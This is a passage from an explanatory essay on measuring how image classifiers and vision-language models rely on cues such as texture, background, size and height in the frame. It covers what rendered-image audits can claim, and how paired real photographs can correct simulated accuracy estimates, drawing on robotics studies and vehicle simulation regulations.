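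The wrong answers are more informative than the fall in accuracy. The network's answer usually matched the skin more closely than the object, whereas a network confused by strange pictures would have given unrelated labels. This agrees with a 2019 experiment in which Geirhos and colleagues blended the shape of one photographed object with the texture of another. Networks trained on ImageNet usually named the texture, while people usually named the shape. In the renders, the main exception was a pitcher, which the network most often called a vase whatever its skin. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that vases in the training photographs have such varied surfaces that the network had to learn their shape.

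Images with conflicting cues show only which cue determines the label when they disagree. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) distinguishes this from how much ordinary recognition depends on each cue. Suppose a network adds up points for each label. A lemon's shape gives "lemon" three points, its peel gives "lemon" one, and zebra stripes give "zebra" five. The network labels a striped lemon "zebra", by five points to three. Yet shape provides three quarters of its evidence for an ordinary lemon, and it would still label a plain grey lemon correctly.

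Removing the texture tests how much the network depends on it, and replacing it with a misleading one tests whether texture can override shape. The same paper adds that the measured preference also varies with how recognisable each cue is and which labels the researchers allow as answers.

### Ruling out rival cues

One way to separate a cue from its rivals is to make a matching change that alters everything except the cue. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) defines reliance on a cue in this way, using edited images:

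reliance = error rate after a misleading edit − error rate after a control edit.

To test whether a model relies on written words, for instance, the misleading edit adds a label naming an object that is not in the picture, and the control edit adds a label naming one that is. Both edits add a sticker, so comparing them cancels any general effect of stickers. For the mug, the misleading edit would be milk, and the control would be a pale coffee of the same brightness. Placebo edits, tested on two models, moved the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

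*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) goes much further and illustrates how much work it takes to identify a cue. It tests vision-language models on rendered scenes of coloured cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones on a grey floor. The models judge statements such as "the cube would fit through the gap between the cylinder and the sphere". A model could take a shortcut by comparing widths in pixels and ignoring distance. Dan chose the statements so that this shortcut gives the right answer exactly half the time. The shortcut gap is how many points better a model does on statements where the shortcut works than on those where it misleads. Over five such relations, the gap was between 18 and 37 points for three leading models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

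Dan warns that a gap does not by itself prove reliance on the shortcut. A model that works out the real layout imprecisely would also show a gap if the misleading statements happened to be harder. This doubt remains for two relations. Whenever the shortcut misleads about whether two objects touch, a third object hides the point of contact. Among false statements that one object stands between two others, the misleading ones are all close calls. Without these two relations, the gaps shrink to between 7 and 29 points.

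The statements about fitting through gaps allow a firmer conclusion, because Dan tested the rival explanations in turn:

- After an adjustment for difficulty, including clutter, hidden parts and closeness to the threshold, gaps of 24 points for Opus 5.5, 56 for GPT-5.5 and 29 for Gemini remained on scenes of medium difficulty.
- Given the objects' positions on the floor and a definition of each relation, all three models answered 99% to 100% of the statements correctly, so they understood the questions.
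- Given exact pixel measurements and distances from the camera along with the picture, the models' gaps on fitting fell from 32, 65 and 45 points to 10, 17 and 20. Most of the failure therefore lies in getting sizes and distances out of the picture.

Even then, the same kind of accuracy gap had different causes in different models. Some objects don't fit but look narrow because they are far away. Others fit but look too wide, usually because the gap runs away from the camera and so looks narrower in the picture. GPT-5.5 was right on about half of the first group and on 10% to 27% of the second. Opus 5.5 was right on at least 80% of the first and on 50% to 73% of the second. So GPT-5.5 seems not to correct size for distance, while Opus 5.5 seems to mostly do so and to have more trouble with gaps that run away from the camera. Training on objects at different distances would address GPT-5.5's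 main weakness and probably help Opus 5.5 less. Each rate is based on 30 statements, so small differences between them mean little.

A tester can also check an explanation by using it to predict a model's answers on new images. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a program built on a language model that does this automatically. The program uses generated and edited images, so its results apply to rendering only indirectly. When it examined a model that detects teddy bears, it first concluded that the model gave higher scores to bears in educational settings. It then generated new pictures of bears with and without such settings and compared the model's scores with its prediction. The highest scores went to pictures in which a child was interacting with the bear. Classrooms tend to contain children,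 so the first results fitted both explanations, and the new pictures were needed to tell them apart.

A developer who misidentifies the cue may waste effort on a repair that doesn't help. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) describes a remedy for reliance on backgrounds that takes little compute: retraining only the network's final layer on pictures that pair objects with random backgrounds. This reduced background reliance in ImageNet classifiers and mostly preserved their accuracy on ordinary pictures. It helped only slightly on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys and other depictions of familiar objects, because the background is not the main way those images differ from ordinary photographs.

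### Do photographs bring out the same reliance?

A rendered result arguably needs no confirmation, because a trained network always returns the same answer for the same pixels. If ResNet-18 changes its answer when coffee becomes milk in a render, that refutes any claim that the network ignores what is in the mug. Photographs are also a poor test of reliance, because a shortcut usually gives the right answer on them and can go undetected for years. Even when Dan placed objects at random, the shortcuts for four of the five relations were right on 82% to 99% of statements.

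A trained network is a fixed function, but it can use different cues for different images. Suppose a network identifies mugs mainly from fine surface detail and falls back on the coffee inside when that detail is missing. A test with smooth rendered mugs would show a strong reliance on coffee, even though the network rarely uses that cue on photographs. Conversely, if a network relies on scratches and stains that the renderer leaves out, no rendered test will reveal it.

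Leclerc and colleagues' photographs do not show whether the results for their three cases hold in real images. The 85% agreement between photographs and renders came from objects in different poses, and the researchers did not photograph the mug with different liquids, panoramas or animal skins. Ruiz and colleagues tested partly hidden objects. In their renders, Swin kept more correct answers than ConvNext when another object blocked most of the view. Swin also did better when the researchers deleted random patches from real ImageNet photographs, but this is a loose comparison because deleted patches look little like a real obstacle.

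Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, asked models which of two objects was closer to the camera. In most pictures, the closer object looks larger and sits lower in the frame. The researchers rendered scenes in which one of these two cues pointed to the wrong object. They also selected real photographs where the same thing happened, using depth sensor readings to determine which object was actually closer. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost when a cue was misleading, calculated from the published scores.

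| Model | Size misleads, renders | Size misleads, photographs | Height misleads, renders | Height misleads, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 40.6 | 14.0 | 60.6 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.2 | 11.7 | 51.6 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 62.6 | 13.6 | 52.2 | 19.8 |
| LLaVA-OV-1.5-8B | 56.6 | 33.1 | 91.2 | 39.7 |
| LLaVA-OV-2-8B | 53.8 | 23.0 | 48.8 | 20.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 49.4 | 18.1 | 70.4 | 29.7 |
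| InternVL3-38B | 59.4 | 16.7 | 74.2 | 24.3 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 55.2 | 24.9 | 64.4 | 45.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 62.0 | 22.8 | 47.8 | 34.1 |
| Average | 53.8 | 19.8 | 62.4 | 27.5 |

Both cues hurt every model on both renders and photographs, but the losses on photographs were less than half as large on average. Zou and Marttinen attribute the smaller losses to natural conflicts being less extreme than the ones they built. Photographs may also contain other hints about depth that the renders lack.

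The finer comparisons transferred less well to photographs. For seven of the nine models, the more harmful cue was the same on renders and photographs, but for Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-4-31B it was size on renders and height on photographs. The renders also poorly predicted which models rely on a cue most. The Spearman correlation between the models' losses on renders and on photographs is 0.18 for size and 0.38 for height. When size was misleading, Qwen3-VL-32B had the largest loss of the nine models on renders but the second smallest on photographs.

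Zou and Marttinen also looked for the cause inside the models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a simple statistical readout of the network's internal state gave the right depth order for 99.0% of the renders in which height was misleading, so the information was present, but the model answered only 42.8% correctly. They then strengthened this internal depth signal while the model was running. When size was misleading, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 90.8% on renders but only from 77.5% to 78.9% on photographs. In Gemma-4-31B, the same intervention raised accuracy from 32.6% to 53.4% on renders and lowered it from 64.1% to 57.4% on photographs.

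If a model handled renders and photographs in the same way, a repair that works on renders should help at least a little on photographs. The evidence is not conclusive, because the researchers had to estimate the depth signal separately for photographs, where their readout was less accurate, and because the photographs left less room for improvement.

Dan also checked the rendered findings on CV-Bench, a public test made mostly of photographs, with some synthetic indoor scenes. The three leading models showed almost no tendency to call the larger object closer, either in the renders or on CV-Bench. The results were different for the other cue, height in the frame. In 88 of the 600 CV-Bench pictures, the object lower in the frame was the farther one, and the models were 10 to 22 points less accurate on these than on the rest. These pictures made up 15% of the test but contained 60% to 82%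 of the models' errors. Dan did not adjust for difficulty, so these figures are an upper limit on the effect of the cue.

In a small set of renders, some objects stood on pedestals so that height in the frame was misleading. The same three models answered 16, 16 and 15 of the 16 such questions correctly. Chance could explain part of the difference. The published scores imply that Opus 5.5 was right on about 90% of the 88 misleading pictures, and a model with that accuracy would get all 16 questions right almost one time in five. GPT-5.5 was right on about 80%, which would produce a perfect score only about 3% of the time. Dan suggests that the errors come from photographs in which it is hard to see what the two objects are standing on, while the bare grey floor in the renders makes this obvious. A tester with only the pedestal scenes would have concluded that none of the three models relied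 on height in the frame.

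## What can an audit without real images claim, and what would a few photographs add?

Photographs of an unusual condition can take hundreds of hours to find or stage, so auditors sometimes work with renders alone. Whether they can responsibly report a finding from such an audit depends on how strongly they word it.

In an imagined audit, the auditor renders 12 digital hand tools in 50 random poses each, once on a workbench and once on grass, for a total of 1,200 images. Classifier A names the tool correctly in 78% of the bench renders and 41% of the grass renders. Classifier B scores 75% on the bench and 60% on grass. The auditor writes that A fails when a tool lies on grass, and readers could take that sentence to mean any of the following.

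| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can a simulation-only audit sign it? |
|---|---|---|
| A mislabelled 354 of 600 grass renders | A log of the images, settings and answers | Yes |
| A's answer depends on the rendered background | The same tools and poses on several surfaces, under the same light | Yes, for renders |
| A depends on the rendered background more than B does | Both models' answers on the same renders, with an interval for the difference between their losses | Yes, for renders |
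| A's answer depends on the background in photographs too | Photographs of real tools on both surfaces | No |
| A will fail on 59% of the tools that users photograph on grass | A random sample of users' photographs | No |

The count of failures is the safest claim, because anyone with the images and the model can check it. The developer gets 354 test cases but no explanation of why the model fails on them.

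To claim that the background changes A's answer, the auditor has to change the surface and keep the tool, pose and light the same. Adding gravel or a patterned carpet would show whether grass itself matters or whether any busy surface has the same effect. The number of tools matters more than the number of images. If accuracy falls on grass for 11 of the 12 tools, chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.006), but if two tools account for most of the loss, the cause may be a flaw in those two digital models. Even a solid result doesn't show that A uses the bench as a cue for tools. That conclusion also needs premises about rival cues and about photographs.

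A loses 37 points and B loses 15. A also loses a larger share of its correct answers (47% against 20%), so its drop is larger by either measure. The auditor can make this claim about renders. A buyer who wants the better model for outdoor use needs the ranking to hold on photographs, and Zou and Marttinen's weak rank correlations give little reason to expect that it will.

Most readers won't assume that the auditor's original sentence, "A fails when a tool lies on grass", refers only to renders, so it is already a claim about photographs. Supporting it requires photographs, but perhaps not many. Suppose the auditor photographs 50 real tools on a bench and again on grass, and A is right only on the bench for 14 tools and only on grass for four. If the background made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time. So 100 photographs can give fair evidence about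 the direction of the effect.

The hardest claim to support is how often the model fails on real photographs. The 59% error rate on grass renders depends on the auditor's 12 tools and on random poses that users may rarely photograph. To estimate the real rate, the auditor needs a random sample of the photographs that users take. With 100 of them, an error rate near 59% would still be uncertain by about 10 points either way.

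### Finding a failure and finding none

Suppose A had done just as well on grass as on the bench. That would be much weaker evidence that A doesn't depend on the background than a difference in performance would be that it does.

A rendered failure proves that the model fails on at least one image of that kind, and it gives the developer something specific to photograph. Rendered failures often recur in photographs, as most of those that Leclerc and colleagues tested did. Others are artifacts of the renderer, as the missed mugs in Chen and colleagues' MuJoCo scenes probably were, and a few photographs will usually reveal these.

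If none of 300 random renders fails, the failure rate for renders drawn in the same way is probably below 1%, but that limit doesn't apply to tools, kinds of grass or lighting that the auditor left out. Suppose a quarter of real tools have some property, such as a green handle, that makes A miss them on grass. A random choice of 12 tools would include none of them about 3% of the time, and a random choice of three would include none about 42% of the time. If digital models of tools usually lack the property, as they might lack rust or wet mud, adding more models won't help. Dan's pedestal scenes could have falsely reassured a tester because their bare floor was easier to read than many photographs.

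An auditor can make a null result more informative by showing that the test can find the weakness. One way is to train a copy of A only on pictures of tools on benches and run the same test on it. If the copy's accuracy falls on grass and A's doesn't, the test had a fair chance of catching this weakness in A. The auditor should also choose the tools, surfaces and ranges before seeing any results, and list them in the report. Otherwise someone could narrow a range until the failures disappear.

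### Relying on an earlier check

An auditor without photographs may cite a study that found good agreement between renders and photographs. That study supports the audit only to the extent that its setup resembles the audit's. Leclerc and colleagues tested one network on objects in a studio room, whereas the imagined audit uses other classifiers and a surface made of thousands of thin blades, which is harder to model than a table. The audit also tests tools, and in their study the hammer and drill tended to show lower agreement.

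A check can also succeed on one question and fail on another. The table gives the sensitivity scores from *A Practical Recipe*, averaged over its five robot policies. For each policy, 0 marks the least harmful change and 1 the most harmful.

| Setting | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
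| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | – |

New objects did the most harm on the real robot and in REALM. In VLA-Arena, layout changes did the most harm and new objects did much less. The comparison didn't include new objects in SIMPLER, so it couldn't show whether they were the main problem there. Yet VLA-Arena was the simulator that ranked the policies in the same order as the real robot when the instructions were reworded. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* argues that a simulator should make policies fail in the way they fail in reality, and a matching ranking on one kind of change doesn't establish that.

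Zhi and colleagues likewise limit their drone results to the task, operating conditions and models they tested. An earlier check best supports a new audit when it covered many models with different training data and included the new audit's objects and conditions. Otherwise, the auditor can still cite it as a reason to take a rendered failure seriously, but not as a substitute for photographs.

### Correcting the renders with paired photographs

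A few photographs can do more than confirm or refute a single finding. If each one matches a particular render (a paired photograph), the pairs measure the rendering gap, and the tester can use that measurement to correct the score on a much larger set of renders:

estimated real score = mean score on all renders + mean of (real score − rendered score) over the pairs.

Suppose A is right on 41% of 10,000 new grass renders. The auditor picks 100 other scenes at random from the same settings, renders them, then recreates them with real tools and photographs them. A is right on 45 of these renders and 55 of the photographs, so the mean difference is 10 points and the estimate of A's accuracy on photographs is 41 + 10 = 51%. The photographs alone would give 55%. The estimate is lower because the 100 scenes happened to be easier than average (A got 45% on their renders, against 41% on the 10,000),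 which probably raised A's score on the photographs too.

The plain correction trusts the renders fully on this point. A tester can instead apply only part of the adjustment:

estimated real score = mean on photographs + w × (mean on all renders − mean on paired renders).

A weight w of 1 gives the plain correction, and a weight of 0 uses only the photographs. The best weight depends on how closely the outcomes on paired images agree. Suppose A is right on both images in 42 of 100 pairs, only on the photograph in 13, only on the render in three, and on neither in 42. The correlation between the two outcomes and the best weight are then both about 0.7. The estimate becomes 55 + 0.7 × (41 − 45), or about 52%. Its standard error is 3.6 points, compared with 3.9 for the plain correction and 5.0 for the photographs alone.

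Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the precision of this estimate for tests of robots and driverless cars. With n pairs, k extra simulated results, a correlation of ρ and the best weight,

variance = (V ÷ n) × (1 − ρ² × k ÷ (k + n)),

where V is the variance of a single real outcome. With unlimited renders, the last factor becomes 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.7 makes it 0.51, so 100 photographs are worth about 196, since 100 ÷ 0.51 = 196. The table shows how many ordinary photographs would match the precision of 100 paired ones. The column for the plain correction assumes that real and rendered outcomes vary equally.

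| Correlation between paired outcomes | Plain correction, unlimited renders | Best weight, 900 extra renders | Best weight, unlimited renders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 71 | 109 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 129 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 167 | 179 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 369 | 526 |

With a correlation below 0.5, the plain correction is less precise than using the photographs alone, because it adds more noise than it removes. The best weight avoids this because it gets closer to 0 as the correlation falls. A tester has to estimate the weight from the pairs, so with few pairs the real gain will be a little smaller than the table shows.

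A correlation of 0.7 is a reasonable guess for a careful test. Leclerc and colleagues found 85% agreement between renders and photographs, with equal numbers of passes and failures on the renders, which implies a correlation of at least 0.7 between the right-or-wrong outcomes. The earlier estimate of 0.89 from the same photographs was for the underlying graded scores, which correlate more closely. For a better classifier, the gain from using renders may be smaller. If it gets 90% of renders right, and 85% of both its passes and its failures recur on photographs, the correlation falls to about 0.5, and 100 photographs used with renders are worth about 135 used alone.

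The correction works only if the tester picks the pairs at random from the same settings as the other renders. Suppose a classifier gets 80% of all renders right, and the tester photographs only the settings it got wrong. If the classifier is right on 30% of those photographs, the mean difference is 30 points and the corrected score is 110%. A tester who wants to study failures closely can photograph 50 passes and 50 failures, then weight the two groups by their shares of all the renders.

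Pairing also takes time, because someone has to find or scan a matching tool, place it at the right angle and reproduce the light. If the correlation is 0.7 and a paired photograph takes more than about twice as long as an ordinary one, a tester would learn more about the average score by taking ordinary photographs.

Even a precise estimate is only an average over the settings the tester chose. The pairs on grass don't measure the gap in dim light or show how often users photograph tools on grass. Luo and colleagues add that estimating an average is only one part of validation, and that rare, severe failures need separate tests.

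### What the correction has saved in practice

Robotics researchers have tried the correction using real trials instead of photographs and a physics simulator instead of a renderer. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested a robot arm on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1 and used the plain correction. For each real attempt, they averaged many simulated ones, shifting the object slightly each time, to make the simulated score less erratic.

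For a policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 real objects, adding 700 simulated ones narrowed the 90% interval for the policy's average score from 0.187 to 0.160. Badithela and colleagues estimate that matching this precision with real trials alone would take over 25% more real objects. This is well short of the near doubling predicted by the formula for the best weight at that correlation. Part of the shortfall probably comes from the plain weight and from their intervals, which remain valid for small samples but gain less from the simulator.

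For a second policy, π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the simulator saved over 20% of the real trials. When the researchers dropped the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator saved no trials. Without that position, the policy succeeded often with most objects, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained. An audit of an accurate classifier would have the same problem, because the classifier's few failures are hard to predict from renders.

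Badithela and colleagues took the extra simulated objects from an online repository and the 120 real objects from their own collection. The mathematical guarantee assumes that all the objects are random draws from the same population. The researchers removed categories with no real counterpart, but the paired and extra objects could still differ in ways the correction cannot detect. An auditor who corrects with 12 scanned tools and then adds 2,000 downloaded ones would have the same problem.

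*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain on a delicate grasping task, using scenes rebuilt from phone scans. Three sets of 20 real trials put the success rate of the policy π0.5 at between 55% and 75%, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points. The correction cut the standard deviation to 2.6 points, and the corrected estimates were all close to the 65% from a larger real sample. Luck probably contributed to this cut, because three estimates are too few to measure a standard deviation reliably. In the 60 published pairs, π0.5 succeeded in both settings 29 times and failed in both 12 times, which gives a correlation of only about 0.32. The formula predicts that a correlation this weak would cut the standard deviation by about 5%, but the reported cut was 77%.

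*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the imagined audit in subject but not in method. It used a similar correction with an adjustable weight to estimate the accuracy of five ResNet image classifiers on ImageNet. The correction made a small labelled sample as informative as one about 50% larger. But the images were all real photographs from the same collection, and only the labels were artificial. Each classifier's confidence in its answer replaced a human judgement of whether the answer was right.

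The method helps a developer who has many photographs and few labels. An auditor of tools on grass has few photographs but can label them easily, because anyone who photographs a hammer already knows it is a hammer. So the 50% is not an estimate of what renders would save the auditor.

A tester can also reduce the number of real trials without using a simulator. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes choosing up to 100 real trials one after another, using a statistical model of how camera position, table height and object position affect success. An auditor could choose photographs the same way, concentrating on conditions where the result is most uncertain. A simple average over those photographs would overrepresent the uncertain conditions, so the auditor would have to reweight them before quoting an overall score.

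### What vehicle regulators require

Rules for driverless vehicles are the most developed official standards for when to accept simulated evidence. They apply to vehicle makers, not to auditors of image classifiers, but address the same problem.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of driverless systems in the EU. The Commission has amended it since, but in its original wording the part on simulation requires a manufacturer, among other things, to:

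- describe the purpose of the test and the assumptions and limitations of the simulation;
- justify that the tolerated difference between simulated and real results is acceptable for that purpose;
- document the data that it used to validate the simulation, and show that they cover the functions being simulated;
- list the validation scenarios and the limits of their settings;
- keep every version of the software that produced data for certification, and trace each result to the set-up that produced it.

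The approval authority examines these documents, and the outcome sets the "envelope" within which the manufacturer may use simulation to support its case. The manufacturer must justify the tolerance for each purpose, which fits the distinction between absolute and relative claims.

The European Commission requires enough validation scenarios that the simulation will perform the same way outside them. This requirement is harder to satisfy, because a finite set of scenarios can make this plausible but can't prove it.

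In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). A companion proposal for a worldwide technical regulation would require virtual, track and real-world testing, so simulation alone would not be enough (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). An amendment proposed that month would also make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

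Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars but is not a regulator, uses a procedure close to the paired sample. Under its virtual testing protocol (Euro NCAP, 2025), a manufacturer first compares its simulation with physical tests, then uses it to predict the car's results over a grid of test conditions. Euro NCAP picks some cells of the grid at random, obtains the manufacturer's simulated data for them and runs the physical tests itself.

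An audit of tools on grass could follow the same steps. The developer would submit rendered results for a grid of tools, surfaces and poses, and the auditor would photograph a random sample of those combinations. Some photographs would then show combinations where the renders showed no failure, which testers tend to skip when they choose for themselves.
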